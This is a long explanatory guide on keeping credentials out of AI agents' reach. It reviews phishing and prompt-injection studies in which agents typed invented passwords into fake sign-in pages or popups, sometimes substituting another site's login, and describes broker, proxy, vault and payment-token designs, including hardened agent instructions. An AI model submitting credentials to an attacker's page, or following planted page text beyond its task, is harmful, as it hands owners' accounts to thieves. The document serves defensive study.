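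For the shop owner, a screenshot of the portal password is an exposure. Typing the password into a fake copy of the portal is a disclosure, and a thief using it to download the shop's invoices is misuse. One step does not always lead to the next. A provider may delete the screenshot without anyone looking at it, and a second factor may stop a thief who has the password. An attacker can also misuse the account without exposure or disclosure of the password, by directing an agent that is already signed in.

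Whether a model can be trusted with a secret depends mainly on how likely the model is to disclose it. Three studies from August to October 2026 gave agents invented credentials and counted how often the agents gave these credentials to an attacker. All three used phishing, in which a fake page or message tricks someone into giving up a secret.

### Checking the destination

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell a real sign-in page from a fake one. It used 15 fictional services, including banks, shops and health services, each with an official web address. In the "directed" setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in. Half of the 512 cases were legitimate. The others used eight kinds of deception, such as a misspelled domain, a bare numerical address or a page behind a certificate warning.

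In the "autonomous" setting, which had 256 cases, the agent held account details for many services and sorted an inbox. Nobody asked it to sign in anywhere, but one message contained a real or fake request to do so.

The researchers counted what agents submitted and ignored what the agents said they had done. They also counted legitimate cases in which the agent submitted nothing, because an agent that never signs in would otherwise get a perfect score.

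All seven models leaked information in both settings. In the directed setting, the rate ranged from 19.9% of phishing cases for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Every model leaked less in the autonomous setting, but largely because it did less. In that setting, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in only 1.8% of phishing cases but submitted nothing in 88.3% of legitimate cases. The 88.3% figure may overstate the problem, since many users would not want an agent to enter a password when they had only asked it to sort their mail.

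The most useful result concerns a simple check. In a quarter of the directed cases, the researchers gave the agent the service's official domain and told it to enter credentials only if the page's domain matched exactly. The table compares this with no guidance:

| Model | Leaked, no guidance | Leaked, with check | Legitimate logins not attempted, no guidance | Legitimate logins not attempted, with check |
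|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |

Five of the seven models became both safer and more useful. A general warning worked less well. When the user asked the agent to vet the link before signing in, GPT-5-mini's leak rate was 9.4%, down from 59.9% with a neutral request, but it failed to complete 46.9% of legitimate logins, up from none. A definite test probably helps because it gives the agent a reason to proceed as well as a reason to stop.

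Part of the gain came from information rather than better judgment. The services were fictional, so an agent without guidance couldn't know their official domains and had to guess from the name. An agent in real use may recognise a large bank's address but probably not a small supplier's.

Even with the check, agents often leaked passwords when the page had the correct domain but used an unencrypted connection. This happened in 81% to 94% of the directed cases with such pages, depending on the model. Someone on the same network could read a password sent that way. The pages passed the check because the instruction mentioned only the domain. They made up 12.5% of the phishing cases, almost exactly the share that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 still leaked, so those two models probably failed on little else. Comparing the full origin, including "http" or "https", would have caught the problem.

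Ahmed and colleagues also studied cases where the message is fake but the need is real, such as a phishing email about a bill the user does owe. In 672 of these cases, the genuine address was available in the account records or an earlier email. The best model, GPT-5-mini, signed in at the right place without leaking anything in 27.7% of them. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never signed in at the right place.

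The agents received web addresses and page text instead of screenshots. An agent that sees only the screen has to read the address bar, which may be cut off or too small to read reliably, so it could do worse on lookalike domains.

### Logins the task didn't need

In CredLeakBench's directed setting, the user wanted the agent to sign in. Guo and colleagues tested whether a page could lead an agent to sign in when the task didn't require it. They copied 80 real web pages and added a popup to each. The popup had a message presenting a login as necessary to continue, a close button, and a login button that led to a fake sign-in page. The 1,175 tasks were ordinary, such as finding or comparing information, and each came with invented personal details that the agent could use.

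The attacker in this experiment knew neither the task nor the model. Software wrote several messages to suit each page and tried them on two test models. If either test model ignored the login button, the software revised the message and tried again.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same agent program. On average, the agents clicked the fake login button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86%, so an agent that started to sign in usually finished the form. Every page succeeded against each model at least once within nine attempts. With GPT-4o in three different agent programs, the average was 79%, so the weakness isn't limited to one program.

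These models were already old when the study appeared in August 2026, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also gave the agents the details as background for the task, which may have suggested that they were meant to use them. The study didn't test legitimate logins for comparison, so it can't show whether a more resistant agent would still sign in when it should. Still, the attack required only a popup, and Guo and colleagues report that the defences they tried reduced the leaks but didn't stop them.

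### A second agent as keeper of the passwords

A developer might try to protect passwords by giving them to a separate agent. Malla and Siby (2026) tested this in *From Monoliths to Swarms* with a team in which one agent assigned the work, several specialists browsed the web, and only a "credential manager" could look up and enter saved logins. They compared the team with a single agent that had all the tools.

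The credential manager was itself a language model. It looked up logins with a tool that decrypted the passwords saved in a Chrome profile, so the passwords entered its context. A credential broker, by contrast, keeps secrets in ordinary software outside the model.

The attack began with an email linking to a product on ebuy.shop. The user asked the agent to reply and look at the link. The page showed an Amazon sign-in form, although its address was unrelated to Amazon. When the attack on the team succeeded, the shopping specialist concluded that it needed the user's Amazon login and requested it from the credential manager, which filled it in.

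Malla and Siby ran 288 trials with four models, and the attacker obtained the full login in 241 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each leaked it in at least 96% of trials. GPT-5.4 leaked it in 40% of trials overall. Its rate was 11% when it worked alone and 69% when it worked as a team of agents. The researchers suggest that doubts about the page were lost when one agent summarised the job for the next.

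In a third of the trials, the agents had hardened instructions. The credential manager was told never to repeat, paraphrase or encode a password, to ignore instructions in web pages, and to refuse to send credentials anywhere except the intended password field. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 75% for the GPT-5.2 team and from 92% to 58% for the GPT-5.4 team, but hardly changed for the Claude models. Each rate comes from only 12 trials, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

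The instructions told the credential manager to check its context before filling in a login, but they left out the most important rule, which was to compare the page's domain with the one saved beside the password. An agent could type the Amazon password into the fake form and still follow nearly every instruction, since the form did have a password field. The experiment's success rates are therefore weaker evidence about well-written instructions than they seem, and CredLeakBench is a fairer test of such instructions.

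Malla and Siby also found that a few agents remarked that the page's title and address didn't match, but still looked for a login saved for ebuy.shop. When they found none, some of them tried the Amazon login instead. Agents that did refuse almost never warned the user about phishing, so the user would have had no reason to be careful with the next message from the same sender.

### Why instructions aren't enough

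A model told to keep a password secret has to interpret that instruction each time, and an attacker can look for a situation the instruction doesn't seem to cover. Even "Never reveal the password" needs interpretation, because signing in means giving the password to a website, and the agent must decide which websites may receive it. In the AgentTell experiment described earlier, agents revealed private facts merely by choosing an option, after the user had told them not to reveal those facts.

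Better models and clearer rules do help. CredLeakBench shows large gains from one sentence and a correct domain name, and a future model might bring the leak rate down to 1%. But a small rate adds up if the agent meets many attacks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and 50 attempts, this is about 39%. Attackers can also improve their odds by first testing a page on a similar model, much as Guo and colleagues did.

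Ordinary software can check whether two web addresses match exactly without a language model, and it gives the same result whatever text the page contains. In the ebuy.shop attack, a program that released passwords only to the saved domain would have released nothing, even if the agent hadn't recognised the trick. If the model never receives the password, planted text can't make it repeat the password either.

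Some secrets are hard to keep from the model. If the owner asks an agent to tidy up a settings page full of access keys, the agent may have to see the page. In such cases, it helps to give the agent clear instructions and to replace the keys afterwards.

### If the owner trusts the provider

Many businesses already keep their email and accounts with large cloud companies, so a shop owner might reasonably trust an AI provider with one more password, especially if the contract limits storage and bars the provider from training on the data. A large provider may well guard its servers better than the owner guards the office PC. An owner whose only worry is that one of the provider's employees could read a screenshot may decide that the risk is acceptable.

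Trust in the model provider doesn't cover others who may hold a copy of the conversation. The agent application's developer, the maker of an add-on and a monitoring service may each keep their own logs. Each has its own employees, storage periods and security, and none is bound by the provider's promise to delete the conversation.

It also does nothing to stop the agent from disclosing secrets. In all three phishing experiments, the agent typed the password into the attacker's page, so the attacker would have received it even if the provider had been honest. The same would happen if the model ran on the shop's own PC. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which Ahmed and colleagues ran locally, had the two highest leak rates in the directed setting. Both are small, and a larger model might do better, but running a model locally doesn't make it less likely to send data to the wrong place.

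A leaked password also exposes more than most other data a business gives its provider, such as a single invoice. A portal password gives access to every invoice the account can see, including future ones, until someone changes it. If the owner has used it elsewhere, a thief can try it there too. An owner who lets the provider see the portal password should at least not use it for anything else.

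## Filling in sign-in forms without showing the model the password

If the model shouldn't know the portal password, a separate program called a credential broker can store it outside the model and enter it. The agent asks the broker to sign in and gets back a signed-in page. The agent may still be able to read the password during the few seconds it is in the form, depending on how the broker handles that step.

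### The procedure

Products differ in the details, but a careful broker does something like this:

When the system receives a sign-in request, it gets the form's origin from the browser and looks for saved logins that list that site. If there are none, it returns "no login for this site".

    login = the one that the owner, or a fixed policy, approves
    if nothing is approved: return "refused"

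    stop the agent's screenshots and page reading
    if the form's origin is still site:
        fill in the form and submit it
    if the sign-in failed: clear every filled field

    if a secret is still on the page:
        keep the agent paused and call the owner
    else:
        resume the agent's screenshots and page reading
        return "signed in" or "failed"
```

Suppose the portal's session has expired and the agent finds a sign-in form instead of the invoice list. It asks the broker to sign in. The broker gets the page's address from the browser, not from the agent, because planted text may have misled the agent about where it is. It finds one saved login for that address, the limited "Invoice agent" account, and asks the owner to approve its use. The agent then stops taking screenshots while the broker enters the password and submits the form. The next screenshot shows the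 invoices, and the broker adds only the words "signed in" to the model's context.

The broker checks the address twice because the owner may take several minutes to answer, and the tab may have moved to another page by then. It also has to check the address of the frame that contains the password field, because a page can embed a form from another site while the address bar still shows the portal.

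Most of the protection against phishing comes from comparing addresses, and a loose comparison can undo it. Suppose the owner saved the login for portal.supplier.example over an encrypted "https" connection:

| Page with the sign-in form | Should the broker fill it in? | Comparison that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| portal.supplier.example, over "https" | Yes | |
| portal.supplier.example, over "http" | No, because others on the network could read the password | One that looks only at the host |
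| portal-supplier.example | No, because anyone could have registered it | A person's quick glance |
| portal.supplier.example.login.example | No, because it belongs to whoever owns login.example | One that looks only at the start of the address |
| forum.supplier.example | Only if the supplier uses the same login there | A wildcard that accepts every subdomain |

### 1Password for Claude

1Password released a broker of this kind for Anthropic's Claude in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, reported the launch on 16 July. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the feature as a beta for paid Claude plans on macOS. It needs a desktop app and a browser extension from each company, so the shop owner couldn't use it on a Windows PC. On a Mac, according to 1Password, it works as follows:

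1. The owner pairs the two desktop apps once. 1Password uses the Mac's code-signing system to check that the request comes from an approved app published by Anthropic. The owner then confirms which 1Password account the app may ask about.
2. When a new agent session starts, Claude's app gives it an identifier and 1Password issues cryptographic keys for it. Every request must prove possession of those keys, and one session can't use logins that the owner approved for another.
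3. At a sign-in page, Claude asks for a login and can add a short reason. The 1Password app shows the owner a prompt with the matching logins already selected. The owner can approve them, choose others or refuse.
4. The app sends the approved login to 1Password's browser extension through an encrypted channel that stays on the Mac. The extension keeps it encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk.
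5. Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login only if the page matches a website saved with it, then submits the form and verifies that the submission happened. If the submission fails, the extension clears every value it filled in.
6. Claude learns whether the attempt succeeded and looks at the page again.
7. The extension discards the login when Claude signals that the task is complete or when the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest.

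1Password's approval prompt is designed to withstand a misled agent. 1Password treats everything in Claude's request as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text, so planted text might influence the stated reason but can't imitate 1Password's own buttons. Anthropic says the owner confirms each choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. Another agent that controls the whole desktop therefore couldn't approve a request just by clicking "Approve", because it can't touch the sensor.

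The nine-hour limit is for tasks that never signal that they have ended. The invoice job takes ten minutes, so the extension should normally discard the login long before the limit. 1Password's wording leaves unclear whether Claude could use the login twice on one approval. It says that an approval lasts until the session ends, which suggests that Claude could, but also that the next request brings another prompt.

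Claude receives the title, username or email address, and saved websites of each approved login. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over to your preferred* reports that usernames are also hidden from agents, but 1Password's description of the Claude version contradicts this. The name "Invoice agent" is of little use to an attacker, though a personal email address would be slightly more useful.

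Agentic Mode deals with a different problem, which is that an agent can operate an unlocked password manager as its user would. While Claude controls a tab, the 1Password extension removes its suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the page, so the agent cannot click them. The mode works even for people who have never connected Claude to 1Password. It recognised only Claude at first, according to Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials*, so the extension presumably behaved as usual for agents from other companies. The user also has to close Claude's tab group before using the extension on other sites, according to 1Password's setup guide.

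1Password promises that the agent can reach only approved items in this mode. But its technical description doesn't mention the extension's automatic sign-in to 1Password's own website, so Hall and Sen's advice to turn that off still applies.

In October 2026, 1Password announced similar connections for other agents, including Meta's Muse, Grok Bot and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. These may work differently from the Claude version. For example, 1Password says that how often it asks for approval may vary between agents.

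All these protections are the companies' own claims, and neither company's guide cites an outside test. An owner can check a small part of them by having Claude sign in to a harmless test account with a made-up password, then searching the conversation and any saved screenshots for leaks of that password. Finding none would prove little about unusual websites or a deliberate attack on the software.

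### The risks 1Password accepts

1Password lists four risks that its design doesn't remove. The first is an attacker who can already run programs on the Mac as the owner or an administrator. A coding agent with a command line under the owner's account poses much the same risk if an attacker uses planted text to take control of it, which is a reason to run the agent under a different account from the broker. 1Password also warns that a malicious or badly made browser extension could interfere with its own extension or try to expose data, and suggests a separate browser profile for anyone who needs untrusted extensions.

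1Password also has to trust Claude's desktop app after pairing. A compromised app could request logins under false pretences, though the owner would still have to approve each release. It could probably do more than 1Password mentions, because the pause during filling seems to depend on Claude's own software. The app might wait for a genuine approval and then keep reading the form while the extension fills it in.

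The third risk is the website and any scripts on its sign-in page. 1Password shortens the exposure by submitting the form immediately, but it can't control what the site or scripts do with the password afterwards.

Finally, 1Password's protections don't cover what the agent does with the account after signing in. The account's limited role at the portal has to restrict those actions.

### Other ways to fill the form

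Many agents run in a remote browser, where a broker on the owner's computer can't fill in forms directly. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) describes 1Password's solution for Browserbase, which provides remote browsers for agents. The 1Password extension runs in the remote browser. When the user approves a request, the approving device sends the login to the extension through an encrypted channel. Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents* adds that users can approve requests on a phone, and that the model and Browserbase's logs never receive the password. But the remote browser has to hold the password in readable form while it fills in the page, so whoever controls the machine running the browser could in principle capture it.

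Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build agents, goes further and stores the passwords on a server, encrypted in either Microsoft's Power Platform or the customer's own Azure Key Vault. The builder ties each password to a website or desktop program, and the agent can then sign in overnight with nobody present. Microsoft says it never exposes the credentials to the AI model. Its documentation describes how passwords are stored and matched to sites or programs, but not how they stay out of the screenshots the model works from.

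Copilot Studio can sign in to desktop programs as well as web pages. This could help with the shop's accounting program, although Microsoft warns that the feature may not work with some programs, such as those written in Java. Copilot Studio recognises a desktop program by its product or process name, which another program could copy. Microsoft's examples of such names include its Edge browser. If a builder stored the portal password for Edge as a desktop program, the check might no longer distinguish one website from another.

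OpenAI's cloud browser can work without a vault because the user types the password. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how the agent pauses at the sign-in page and a second model checks the request and destination for signs of phishing. The user sees the address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page before typing. The username and password then go straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says that it doesn't store them and that the agent's model can't see them.

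OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) say the browser also supports password managers, but don't explain how the password managers identify the destination. A password manager normally compares the saved address with that of the page the user has open. If it treats OpenAI's form as part of ChatGPT, it can't check whether the remote page is the real portal, so the user has to judge that from the displayed address.

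MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes mixed results the day after the launch. The reviewer couldn't get sign-in to work in Safari on a Mac, but it worked on an iPhone for a site with a simple login. On a second site, the reviewer had to take over the browser and solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. The review tested convenience rather than security, but the need to take over the browser points to a risk. OpenAI's promise covers passwords typed into its secure form and may not cover a password that the user types directly into the page after taking over.

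Developers who build their own agents often use placeholders, which trusted software later replaces with the secret. Earlier versions of Browser Use, a program that lets a model operate a browser, gave the model names such as "x_pass" and put the real values into the form after the model had replied. The developer could restrict each value to a site. Browser Use now has the model call a function, type_secret, with the secret's name. The function checks the address of the frame that will receive the keystrokes. If it can't establish that address, it refuses to type any secret that the developer has restricted to a site.

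This protects better against accidental disclosure than against a deliberate attack. The current version also lets the model write Python code, which runs in a process that holds the secrets in memory. Planted text could therefore lead the model to write code that reads the password and sends it elsewhere. Browser Use acknowledges that the arrangement "is not a sandbox" and recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted tasks. A virtual machine would protect the owner's other files but not the password, which would still be inside it.

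Skyvern, a browser automation service, also uses placeholders. It gives the model an identifier for each password, and the model decides where on the page to type it. The browser software then replaces the identifier with the real password from a vault such as Bitwarden or 1Password. A misled model could choose a field on an attacker's page, so a developer should find out what prevents the replacement on the wrong site.

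Skyvern handles one-time codes in the same way. An authenticator app calculates a six-digit code from a key *K*, which the site shared with the app during setup, and the time *t* in seconds:

*code* = Truncate(HMAC(*K*, ⌊*t* ÷ 30⌋)) mod 10⁶

HMAC mixes the key with the time in a way that nobody can practically reverse, and Truncate extracts a number from the result. The code changes every 30 seconds, and any program that has *K* can calculate it without the owner's phone. Skyvern therefore asks the user for *K* and explains how to find it in a password manager or behind the QR code. According to Skyvern, prompts and recordings show a placeholder such as "BW_TOTP" in place of the code. Browser Use similarly uses a stored key and types only the current code.

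If the owner stores *K* beside the password, a thief who breaks into the vault gets both factors, though the code still stops a thief who has only the password. For codes that arrive by email or text message, Skyvern's *Handle 2FA* describes ways to send them to the service automatically. An owner who sets up forwarding should limit it to messages from the supplier, because forwarding the whole inbox would also hand over password-reset links for other accounts.

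The website receives the password in every case, and malware on the computer that fills in the form may be able to read it. Beyond that, the six designs expose it to different parties:

| Design | Who or what can read the password | What the model receives | What decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | 1Password's software on the Mac | Username, saved websites and the result | 1Password's comparison of addresses, after the owner approves |
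| 1Password with Browserbase | The approving device and the remote browser | No password, according to both companies | 1Password's choice of login, after the user approves |
| Copilot Studio | Microsoft's storage or the customer's vault, and the computer that signs in | No password, according to Microsoft | A domain or program name set by the builder |
| OpenAI's form | The user and the remote browser | The signed-in page | A review model and the user |
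| Browser Use | The agent's computer, code written by the model and anyone watching a live view | The secret's name, and the value if it is visible in a screenshot | The site set by the developer, if any |
| Skyvern | The vault and Skyvern's browser software | A placeholder | The model chooses the field |

### Where the procedure can fail

**A lookalike site** is the easiest case for a broker that compares addresses. If a phishing email leads the agent to portal-supplier.example, 1Password should find no matching login, however convincing the page looks to the model. The weak point is how the owner reacts when no login appears. In its setup guide, 1Password tells users to edit the saved address to match the sign-in page. This is good advice if the supplier has moved its portal, but on a lookalike page it would approve the fake site. Before changing the saved address, the owner should open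 the portal from a bookmark or an old invoice and compare the addresses.

OpenAI's form has no saved address to compare with the site's address, so a convincing fake site only has to get past the review model and the user. The review model may be good at spotting fakes, but the agents in CredLeakBench often submitted passwords to similar fake sites, and a busy user may not notice a misplaced hyphen in the address.

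**A page that displays the password** is harder to guard against. A badly built portal might respond to a login with an error message that repeats the password in readable letters, and the agent's next screenshot could carry a copy into the context. Anthropic says that after 1Password fills in a login, it checks that the page doesn't expose any credentials. A search for the exact text could miss a password that the page splits across two lines, draws as an image or displays a few seconds later. Anthropic warns that Claude can't filter sensitive content out of what it sees in its tabs, so it could see any password that does appear.

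Browser Use searches the text it returns to the model for each secret, including reversed and encoded versions, but it doesn't alter screenshots. Its earlier guide recommended turning off the model's vision for this reason. That isn't practical for an agent that has to rely on screenshots.

**A failed sign-in** can leave the password in the form. For example, the portal might reject the form because the owner hasn't accepted its new terms. If the broker then lets the agent resume, the agent may click "show password" to find out what went wrong. 1Password clears the fields before it reports a failed submission. But a portal can also receive the form and then reject the password. Most sites then empty the password field, but if one doesn't, the broker has to detect that the sign-in failed even though the submission went through. The broker should also limit the number of attempts, since repeatedly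 trying an old password can lock the account.

A screenshot taken during filling usually shows only dots for the password. One-time codes often appear in plain digits but soon expire, so the greater danger is a form that displays the password readably. Claude's pause during filling should keep the password out of its own screenshots. The pause doesn't stop a screen recorder or a second agent on the same desktop, and software that captures images in the background may still hold an image taken just before the pause ended. A broker should discard any image taken while the form was filled in.

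Recordings made for other purposes need the same care. Copilot Studio can keep screenshots of each run, for seven days to indefinitely, so that a company can investigate mistakes. If a screenshot shows a password, the password stays on record long after the sign-in. Microsoft also lets administrators keep logs without screenshots, which makes errors harder to trace but is probably the better choice for runs that sign in with stored passwords.

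**An owner who approves requests without reading them** loses the protection of the prompt, but 1Password still compares addresses and won't fill the portal password into a lookalike page. Careless approval can still sign the agent in to a real service that the task doesn't need. For example, planted text on a supplier's page might lead the agent to open the owner's bank and request that login, giving the plausible reason that it must check whether an invoice has been paid. The bank's address matches, the owner touches the fingerprint sensor out of habit, and the agent is signed in to the bank account.

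The best protection is to limit which passwords the broker can release. 1Password pairs with one account at a time, so the owner could connect Claude to a 1Password account that contains only the portal login. The agent could still request the bank password, but no prompt could release it.

If the only login available is the limited portal account, a fixed policy can replace the prompt for routine work, since asking the owner every Monday whether to use that account adds little. Microsoft's stored credentials work without prompts, which suits an overnight invoice run as long as the builder avoids wildcards and stores no broader login. Removing the prompt would be reckless if the agent had access to a full set of personal passwords.

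### Passkeys and sign-in through another provider

1Password for Claude fills in usernames, passwords and one-time codes. It doesn't yet support passkeys, and sites that use a button such as "Sign in with Google" may not work as intended.

With a passkey, the broker has no password to hide. The owner's device or password manager holds a private key and uses it to sign a challenge from the website. Each challenge is new, so nobody can reuse a recorded signature. The browser also ties the signature to the site's address, so a lookalike site can't use it to enter the real account. The broker still has to decide whether the agent may sign in, because a valid signature opens a session just as a password does. The procedure would keep the approval step but drop most of the precautions about filling and clearing the form.

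A passkey on a phone is harder to use with a remote browser, because the phone normally has to be near the computer that runs the browser, and that computer is in a data centre. A password manager can avoid this problem by storing passkeys itself and running in the remote browser, but the agent's software would then need a way to request a signature and wait for approval.

"Sign in with Google" gives the agent more access than a task that needs only the portal requires, even when the broker works correctly. The portal sends the browser to Google's sign-in page, where a broker that compares addresses finds a match and offers the owner's Google login. The agent then has a Google session. If the browser keeps that session, the agent may need only a click or two to enter other services that accept the same Google account, with no further password form for the broker to check. It may also be able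 to open the owner's email.

The simplest solution is to give the "Invoice agent" account its own username and password at the portal, which avoids Google. If the supplier accepts only Google accounts, the owner can create one for the agent and use it for nothing else.

When neither the broker nor the supplier supports a suitable method, the owner can sign in by hand. They open the agent's browser profile before the agent starts, use their passkey or solve the CAPTCHA, and then let the agent work in the signed-in session. Developers who don't want the program to type a login can do something similar in Browser Use by starting the agent from a saved cloud profile or a copy of a Chrome profile. The copied profile should be the agent's own rather than the owner's everyday one.

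## Server-side services that use a secret for the agent

A broker that fills in a sign-in form leaves the agent in a signed-in session, where it can try anything the account allows. Another design gives the agent no session. The agent asks a separate service for invoice 1042, and the service uses the secret to fetch the file, then returns it to the agent. This works best if the supplier offers a programming interface (API), which lets a program request an invoice with an access key instead of clicking through web pages.

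### One request, step by step

Suppose the supplier has an API and has issued the shop an access key. The owner stores the key in the service as a connection called "supplier". The service could run on a server, or on the office PC under a different account from the agent's. A request then goes like this:

1. The agent names the connection "supplier", the action "download invoice" and the number 1042. Its request contains no key and no web address.
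2. The service establishes which agent is asking.
3. It checks its policy: whether this agent may use this action, whether 1042 looks like an invoice number, and whether the agent has reached its daily limit.
4. It composes the web request itself, adds the key and sends the request to the supplier's server.
5. It checks that the reply is a document of a plausible size and removes any secrets, such as a key repeated in an error message.
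6. It records the agent, the action, the invoice number and the outcome, but not the key.
7. It saves the file in the invoice folder and tells the agent that the invoice has arrived.

For the second step, a service on the same machine can ask the operating system which account a program runs under. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that does this instead of trusting the name an agent gives for itself. The check is more useful if the agent has its own account, because otherwise any program the owner runs could pass as the agent. CapSeal also requires each request to carry a new sequence number, a random value and the current time, so that nobody can record a request and send it again.

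The fifth step is easy to get wrong because a search for the stored key won't find a secret that the supplier's server has just created. For example, some servers answer a download request with a signed link, a web address that works for anyone who has it until it expires. The service should follow the link itself and return only the file. The service also can't make the invoice safe to read, because any instructions that someone has planted in the remarks field will reach the agent with the rest of the document.

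Many developers don't use a service like this. Kim and colleagues report that many frameworks for building agents still guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, settings that a program normally passes to every program it starts.

### A narrow operation and a general proxy

Some services do little more than hide the key. A credential-adding proxy attaches the key to whatever web request the agent has composed and forwards it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, describes a proxy that runs beside each agent and holds its keys for services such as GitHub. The proxy limits the number, size and destination of the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't read the keys.

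The attacker may not need to read them. Let *K* be the set of requests that the supplier's server accepts with the shop's key, and *P* the set that the service is willing to forward. The agent can then carry out

*A* = *K* ∩ *P*

If the proxy checks only that a request is going to the supplier's server, *P* includes everything in *K*, and *A* is simply *K*. The table assumes that the supplier issues one kind of key, which can do everything the owner can:

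| What a misled agent might do | Agent holds the key | General proxy | "Download invoice" operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download invoice 1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Download all the other invoices | Yes | Yes | Up to the daily limit |
| Place an order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the delivery address | Yes | Yes | No |
| Create a second access key | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy the stored key for use elsewhere | Yes | No | No |

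The general proxy improves only the last row, and what the row above it describes can undo that improvement. If the agent asks the supplier for a second key, the proxy forwards the request, and the reply contains the new key, which an attacker could then copy.

A general proxy is still better than giving the agent the key. It keeps the key out of the agent's context and logs, and the owner can replace the key in one place or cut the agent off by stopping the proxy. But its limits on the size and number of requests do little against a single harmful one, such as a request to change the shop's bank details.

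CapSeal limits the agent to narrower operations than a general proxy does. Each permission it issues for web requests specifies the method, the server, the path and the structure of the data the agent may send. The service checks all of these before it uses the key. It runs only remote commands that fit an approved template, and it verifies the identity of the machine it connects to. Someone has to write these rules for every operation and update them when the supplier changes its API, which probably explains why general proxies are popular.

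The evidence that narrow permissions help is weaker than the argument for them. Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. When they prompted the agents to reveal an API key, both other systems exposed it in every trial and CapSeal never did. They also tried to make the agents use their keys on the wrong server or for the wrong command. This failed under all three systems, so the test could not show an advantage for CapSeal. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request in a local test.

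### A test of one commercial vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of Corvic AI, where all five authors work. They ran the tests in their own tenant, the separate area that a shared cloud service gives each customer. The study is therefore not independent, though it reports a failure and lists much that it didn't test.

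In this design, code written by the agent runs in a sandbox and receives the name of a connection but not its key. The vault adds the key to requests that go to the connection's registered server. On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, one with a connection to FRED, a source of US economic data, and one with a connection to GitHub. They decided in advance what result would count as a pass for each probe.

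They searched for keys in several places:

- The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none contained anything that looked like a key.
- None of the 12 files where programs commonly keep credentials existed.
- A request to GitHub that the code had prepared but not yet sent contained no key.
- Three echo services, which return a copy of whatever they receive, got no key.
- OpenAI's server, which neither connection covered, rejected the sandbox's requests for lack of a key.
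- Two internal addresses where cloud machines often obtain credentials didn't answer within six seconds.

A sandbox with no working vault could have passed all of these probes, so the researchers also requested the details of the signed-in GitHub user. GitHub returned them even though the code supplied no key. All 16 security probes, in seven categories, gave the expected result.

FRED refused the vault's call because the vault sent the key in a request header, and FRED expects it in the URL. The key didn't leak, and the researchers scored this failure separately from the security probes. Therefore, only the GitHub experiment showed the vault using a key successfully while keeping it hidden.

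Sixteen probes are too few to estimate how often the vault would fail. The researchers didn't test redirects, browser tools or a registered server that an attacker had taken over. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts stored keys or separates its customers, and they tested only one tenant, so they couldn't show whether one customer's agent can use another customer's key. The probes were fixed pieces of code, so they don't show what happens when planted text misleads a model. Kenney and colleagues call testing this the most valuable next step.

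The study also leaves open whether the vault would limit what a key can do at GitHub. The one successful call only read an account's details. If the key also allowed the agent to delete a project, nothing in the results suggests that the vault would block it. The researchers also scored each threat by multiplying a 1-to-5 rating for likelihood by a 1-to-5 rating for impact. They estimated that the vault lowers the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments rather than measurements, but they fit the formula above, since hiding a key does not shrink *K*.

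### Payment tokens

Payment companies have gone further than most in limiting what a credential can do. Suppose the owner wants an agent to reorder printer paper for $84 from the office-supplies shop. Instead of the card number, the shop could receive a payment token that works once, for that seller, up to that amount and for a short time. If the token names seller *M*, maximum amount *L* and expiry time *T*, a charge of amount *a* by seller *m* at time *t* should succeed only if

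*m* = *M*, *a* ≤ *L* and *t* < *T*

and nobody has used the token before. An attacker who copied it could do very little with it.

**OpenAI and Stripe** designed a scheme of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, it works as follows:

1. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out.
2. OpenAI sends the card details directly to the seller's payment company, along with an "allowance" that names the seller, the checkout session, the currency, the maximum amount and the expiry time.
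3. The payment company returns a token tied to that allowance.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the seller, who completes the sale.

Stripe's version, the shared payment token, was the first to follow the specification. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* says the token never reveals the card number and whoever issued it can revoke it at any time. In Stripe's documents, "the agent" that sets the limits has its own Stripe account, so the term refers to the business running the agent as well as its software. That business should set the maximum from the order the buyer approved, because planted text could raise the amount if the model could choose it.

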